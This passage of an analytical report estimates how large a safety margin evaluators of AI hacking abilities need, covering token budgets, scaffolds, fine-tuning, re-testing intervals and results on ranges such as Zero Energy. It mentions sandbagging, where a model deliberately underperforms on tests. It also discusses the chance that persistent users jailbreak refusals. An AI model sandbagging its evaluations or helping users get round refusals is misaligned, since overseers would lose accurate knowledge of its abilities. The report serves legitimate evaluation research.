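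Redwood also warns that a model might deliberately do badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model on similar tasks can remove this behaviour if it also holds back on those tasks and the grading reliably separates good work from bad. Hacking exercises suit this remedy better than many other dangerous tasks because a captured flag confirms success even when the attack is beyond the grader's own skill. The training may still fail on a model that holds back only on the few tasks that matter most. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows testers to use a conservative upper bound if they cannot overcome sandbagging.

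### Testing again after release

Re-testing lets a developer measure later gains instead of forecasting them. If the developer re-tests often enough, the safety margin only has to cover gains that might appear before the next test and during the time the developer needs to respond. A developer that tests only once needs a margin that covers all gains over the model's life.

Even reassessing models every three months, the interval that Anthropic abandoned, may be too slow. Palisade's work on InterCode-CTF took only five weeks, so a gain of that size could appear and spread between assessments. OpenAI instead promises to watch for new techniques and reassess "as needed", which could catch a new scaffold within days but sets no deadline.

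Labour is the main obstacle to frequent tests. The computation for AISI's capture-the-flag suite would cost only a few thousand dollars per model, but METR's protocol allows up to $2 million and a month for a full evaluation. METR estimated that ten evaluations a year would cost $20 million, and thought that spending much more than this would become a significant expense for the smallest leading developers. Re-testing old models whenever someone finds a better scaffold would add to the cost. AISI proposes reporting success as a curve against the token budget, which would save some of this work because readers could see what a larger budget adds without a new test.

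Once a model's weights are public, defenders can still learn of risks from later tests, but the developer cannot add safeguards to the copies that people already have. The decision to publish therefore depends on a forecast of what people will do with the weights over the following years, including what they will do with training methods that do not exist yet. METR's proposal to check evaluators' declarations against later results would at least show how accurate such forecasts have been.

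## How large a margin the evidence supports

Current safety policies leave the size of the margin to the developer's judgement, but the published studies contain enough numbers for a rough estimate. The estimate below is an illustration, and no evaluator has adopted it. In this hypothetical case, a developer tests a leading model on hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a simple scaffold that its staff have debugged. The developer considers a model dangerous if it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert eight hours. The margin is how far below eight hours the measured time horizon must be before the developer can call the model safe.

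### The allowance for more tokens

AISI estimates that leading models have an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, a sevenfold rise, or about 2.8 doublings. To allow for extra tokens alone, the developer would need a measured horizon below about 70 minutes.

The same gap can be measured in months of progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons on its 2.5-million-token tests had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, new models would need about 13 months to reach 14 hours on the small budget, as current models already do on the large one.

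AISI's trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the large budget. If the doubling time shrinks accordingly, from 4.7 to 2.9 months, 2.8 doublings take about 8 months. This second figure measures how out of date the small-budget result is, because leading models with plenty of tokens could already manage two-hour tasks about 8 months earlier.

Both figures depend heavily on the assumed pace. The last two rows use the doubling times that The Decoder reported for the past year's models.

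| Assumed doubling time | Basis | Time for 2.8 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 22 months |
| 4.7 months | AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 13 months |
| 2.9 months | The same, 60% steeper | 8 months |
| 67 to 91 days | Past year, small budget | 6 to 8 months |
| 40 to 50 days | Past year, large budget | 4 to 5 months |

The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out of AISI's data, so it doesn't depend heavily on any one model. The bigger risk is that the trend has changed. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend substantially, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

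The estimate of 2.8 doublings could also be wrong. The 14-hour horizon may be longer than any task AISI tested. If the true horizon were 8 hours, the gap would be two doublings, or about 9 months at the 4.7-month pace. If attackers spend far more than 50 million tokens, the gap is larger.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* offers a rough check from a different set of tests. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 hours when researchers re-ran its failures with 10 million tokens. That is about 1.8 doublings, or 10 months of progress at the paper's 5.7-month doubling time. But re-running only the failures gives the model a second chance at them, so luck accounts for part of the rise.

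### Scaffolds, fine-tuning and new checkpoints

Studies of scaffolds and fine-tuning mostly report gains in percentage points. METR's 2024 protocol can be used to roughly convert these into changes in the horizon. Under its formula, a gain of 10 points on each of five task lengths doubles the horizon.

| Source of gain | Evidence | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens | AISI's horizons at two budgets | 2.8 doublings |
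| Better scaffold | 8 points (METR, GPT-4), 14 points (Fan and colleagues) | About 1 doubling |
| Fine-tuning | At most 4 points from the extra methods tried on gpt-oss, 8 for GPT-6 Cyber | About 0.6 doublings, if attackers can fine-tune |
| New checkpoint | Mythos Preview, 3 then 6 completions in 10 | None, because the developer should test it |

The scaffold allowance assumes that the testers started from a competent set-up. Repairing Meta's and InterCode-CTF's set-ups raised scores by 69 and 42 points, which would convert to between four and seven doublings. A margin that large would be useless in practice, so a tester who suspects such faults should fix the test.

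A new checkpoint gets no allowance because the developer can test it before anyone else uses it.

Measurement error needs its own allowance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives Sol average success rates of 98% for simulated network attacks, 91% for vulnerability research and 56% for evading detection. Irregular's later report on GPT-6 Astra gives Sol 94%, 85% and 51% in the same three areas. If Irregular tested the same version of Sol both times, chance or small changes in the test moved its scores by four to six points, which is about as large as the allowance for fine-tuning.

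### Why the gains do not simply add up

Adding 2.8, 1 and 0.6 gives 4.4 doublings, a factor of about 21. The true total could be smaller, because different improvements often help with the same tasks. Suppose a model fails 70 of 100 tasks. A better scaffold would let it solve 15 of those, and a larger budget would let it solve 25, but 10 tasks are included in both counts. An attacker who uses both improvements gains 30 tasks, not 40. Such overlap is likely when the scaffold saves tokens by keeping better notes.

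The total could also be larger. On Project Zero's corrected memory-corruption tests, the Naptime scaffold and repeated attempts together added more than twice the sum of their separate gains. Evaluators therefore can't safely use the sum of separate gains as an upper or lower limit.

The token allowance is the most solid part of the estimate, because an attacker with money can buy more tokens without changing anything else. A margin of three doublings would therefore be lenient in the hypothetical case. With a margin of 4.4 doublings, a model would pass only if its measured horizon were below about 23 minutes.

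The developer could replace much of this guesswork by running the model with a simple scaffold and with the best one available, each at a small and a large budget. It would compare the result from the best scaffold and the large budget with the threshold. The other three combinations would show how much the better scaffold and the larger budget each contributed, and whether their gains overlapped. The margin would then only have to cover error, fine-tuning and ideas that the testers had not tried.

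### What should change the margin

If a test stops while the success rate is still rising, the developer can estimate the unmeasured rise from the gain per doubling of the budget. If an attacker can spend 16 times as much as the tester, or four doublings, the developer should allow for 20 more points when the success rate is still gaining 5 points per doubling, and 4 more when it is gaining 1. If the curve is flat, no allowance is needed for tokens, but one is still needed for scaffolds. Each time the price of tokens halves, the attacker's money buys one more doubling. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra tokens stop helping a model solve harder tasks.

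The size of the margin depends as much on the type of release as on the budget. For a hosted model, the margin only has to cover gains made before the developer can re-test the model and restrict access. For open weights, it must cover fine-tuning and every later improvement in method.

Open models' lag behind the leaders may not make them safer, because extra tokens could make up for it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 13-month estimate for extra tokens is longer than either gap. An attacker who gives an open model 20 times the tokens might therefore match the small-budget score of a closed model half a year ahead of it, provided the open model uses long runs about as well as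 closed models do.

Attackers already have a reason to try to get more offensive skill out of released models. Martin (2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) largely attributes the lower cost of attacks to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The NCSC also says the weaknesses these attackers exploit are not new. The relevant danger threshold for such attacks is low, and a margin below the eight-hour threshold provides no information about them.

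The margin needs to allow for retries only when the attacker can practise on a private copy of the target and the test reports single attempts. Against a live target, the measured score may already be too high because tests often lack defenders. TechInformed notes that the simulated network completed by the open model Kimi K3 had none. Better models also seem little better at staying hidden. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-5.5 scored 54%, Sol 51% to 56% and Astra 52%, while Astra scored 100% in the other two areas. If a stronger model does not evade detection better, giving the same model more tokens may not help much either. Still, a developer should not reduce the margin for this reason until tests with defenders cover more than a few set-ups.

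### Points, hours or months

A margin in percentage points is the easiest to apply, because the evaluator adds it to the score. AISI's example of a model that rises from 5% to 30% with more tokens would give a margin of 25 points. But that margin doesn't transfer to other tests. On a suite of easy exercises, a model near 100% has no room for a 25-point gain, even if it could still improve a lot on harder attacks.

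Time horizons avoid part of this problem because they describe the difficulty of the tasks, so a margin of 2.8 doublings means the same at 10 minutes as at 2 hours. They fail at the top of the scale, where suites such as AISI's don't have long enough tasks.

The margin should be in the same unit as the threshold, with months reserved for deciding when to test again. Months help a bank or a hospital know how long it has to prepare, but they make a poor rule for developers because they depend on how fast everyone else's models improve. Suppose a developer had promised a 12-month margin and its model was 2.8 doublings below the threshold. That distance equals 22 months by AISI's November 2025 estimate and 13 months by its February 2026 estimate, so the developer kept its promise. At the 60% steeper pace, it equals 8 months, and the developer has broken its promise without changing its model.

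### An expiry date for test results

People keep finding better ways to use a model, so a test result should have an expiry date. Suppose the developer in the invented case repeats the test with a good scaffold and a large budget, and the model levels off at a horizon of two hours. The threshold is two doublings away. The developer reserves one doubling for scaffolds it didn't think of, which leaves one for future methods.

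If those methods improve an existing model as fast as new models have been improving, the remaining doubling is used up in 4.7 months. At a quarter of that pace, it lasts about 19 months. The shorter period is cautious because new models also benefit from better training, which a finished model does not get. Even 4.7 months could be too long, since Palisade needed only five weeks for its work on InterCode-CTF. A result should therefore also expire after any important change, such as the release of a new checkpoint, theft of the weights, or publication of a scaffold that greatly improves a similar model.

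A developer cannot withdraw open weights once an expiry date passes, so it needs a forecast that covers years of use. Three years would add nearly eight doublings at the faster pace and about two at the slower pace. The developer can justify almost any decision with a range that wide.

Two researchers identified only as Eli and Joel tried to narrow it for SaferAI, a quantitative risk assessment group. They took Davidson and colleagues' estimates of what each post-training enhancement is worth in extra training compute and looked for a trend over time. They call the resulting rates "very rough", admit to a lot of guesswork and conclude that the existing data are not enough for a good forecast.

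Eli and Joel think it is especially important to find out how enhancements combine. If two of them are each worth a fivefold increase in training compute, the pair might be worth 25 times if the gains multiply, or only about five times if both fix the same weakness. Over several years of new techniques, the two assumptions would produce very different forecasts. Eli and Joel also want experiments on tests of dangerous abilities, since an average over general tasks may not apply to hacking.

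### Whether every model would fail

A developer could object that a large enough margin makes every model fail. A margin of 4.4 doublings with an eight-hour threshold would fail nearly all leading models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's small budget, would pass, while a current leader with a horizon of 2 hours would far exceed the threshold once the margin was added.

But that leader should fail. AISI estimates that it reaches 14 hours with more tokens, so the small-budget result would have been misleading and the margin would have caught the error. The recent model whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours is a harder case. It also fails on the small budget. On the large budget it is one doubling below the threshold, and an allowance of one doubling for scaffolds brings it to the threshold. Better testing therefore turns a clear failure into a close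 decision, which the developer could settle by trying more scaffolds.

A developer that does not want to apply a large margin can thus justify a smaller one by testing more thoroughly. A model that fails the test need not be banned, but its developer can no longer argue that it lacks the ability and has to rely on safeguards or restricted access. Those measures also hinder engineers who repair flaws, because they need many of the same abilities as attackers. A margin that no serious model could meet would hinder them without distinguishing one model from another. With a margin that large, the developer would do better to drop the claim of inability and spend the money on testing its safeguards.

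### Zero Energy

AISI's December 2026 results on its Zero Energy range include models on both sides of this line. AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network also went through a security design review. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

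A margin below the threshold no longer has a purpose for the two Astra models, because OpenAI already rates both as Critical, the highest category. AISI's result supports that rating. Success rates on this range can no longer show improvement, but time and cost can. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The uncertainty about later gains now applies to the safeguards, because users will keep looking for new jailbreaks. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests. If failures were independent, someone who made ten requests would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Real requests are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky. But a developer that relies on refusals also needs to allow for persistent users in its jailbreak tests.

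Defenders also need to know what these models cannot do. Zero Energy had no security team, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. More tokens or a better scaffold could change that, so defenders of such targets should treat the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

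Evaluators can still argue from inability for weaker models, at least for some attacks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights. CAISI (2026) calls the assessment preliminary and places the model significantly below the most recent leaders. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures progress in exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never gained full control over what code the target ran, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

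A gap of 44 points is far larger than the gains that competent testers have later found from better scaffolds. This is reasonable evidence that users will not quickly bring Kimi K3 up to the leaders' level at this kind of work. It does not show that the model is safe to publish, because zero successes on 41 tasks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The model also completed a simulated network attack in the same assessment, and its safeguards blocked neither kind of task.

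The margin matters most for Sol, which OpenAI rates High, one level below Critical. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers the Astra results evidence of this ability and thinks Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If Sol solved it in a re-test, the same reasoning would count against its High rating.

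Irregular's results give reasons to expect either outcome. Sol found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in current mobile phones. It solved 19 of 197 challenges on real products and 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, though its average success rate on the scenarios was only 28%. Irregular says Sol struggled with hardened targets and lost coherence on long tasks. Better note-keeping might help it stay coherent, but Irregular already reported the challenge results from whichever scaffold worked best, so the easiest gains may already have been made.

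Sol's failures on Zero Energy do not show how close it was to succeeding. Even twelve failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%. A single obstacle in the network could also stop one model every time but never stop a slightly more skilled one. A useful re-test would run Sol with several budgets and scaffolds and record how far it got each time. If it still got further with every increase in the budget, AISI's failed runs would be weak evidence for OpenAI's lower rating. If it stopped at the same point whatever the testers tried, a margin of one or two doublings might be enough.
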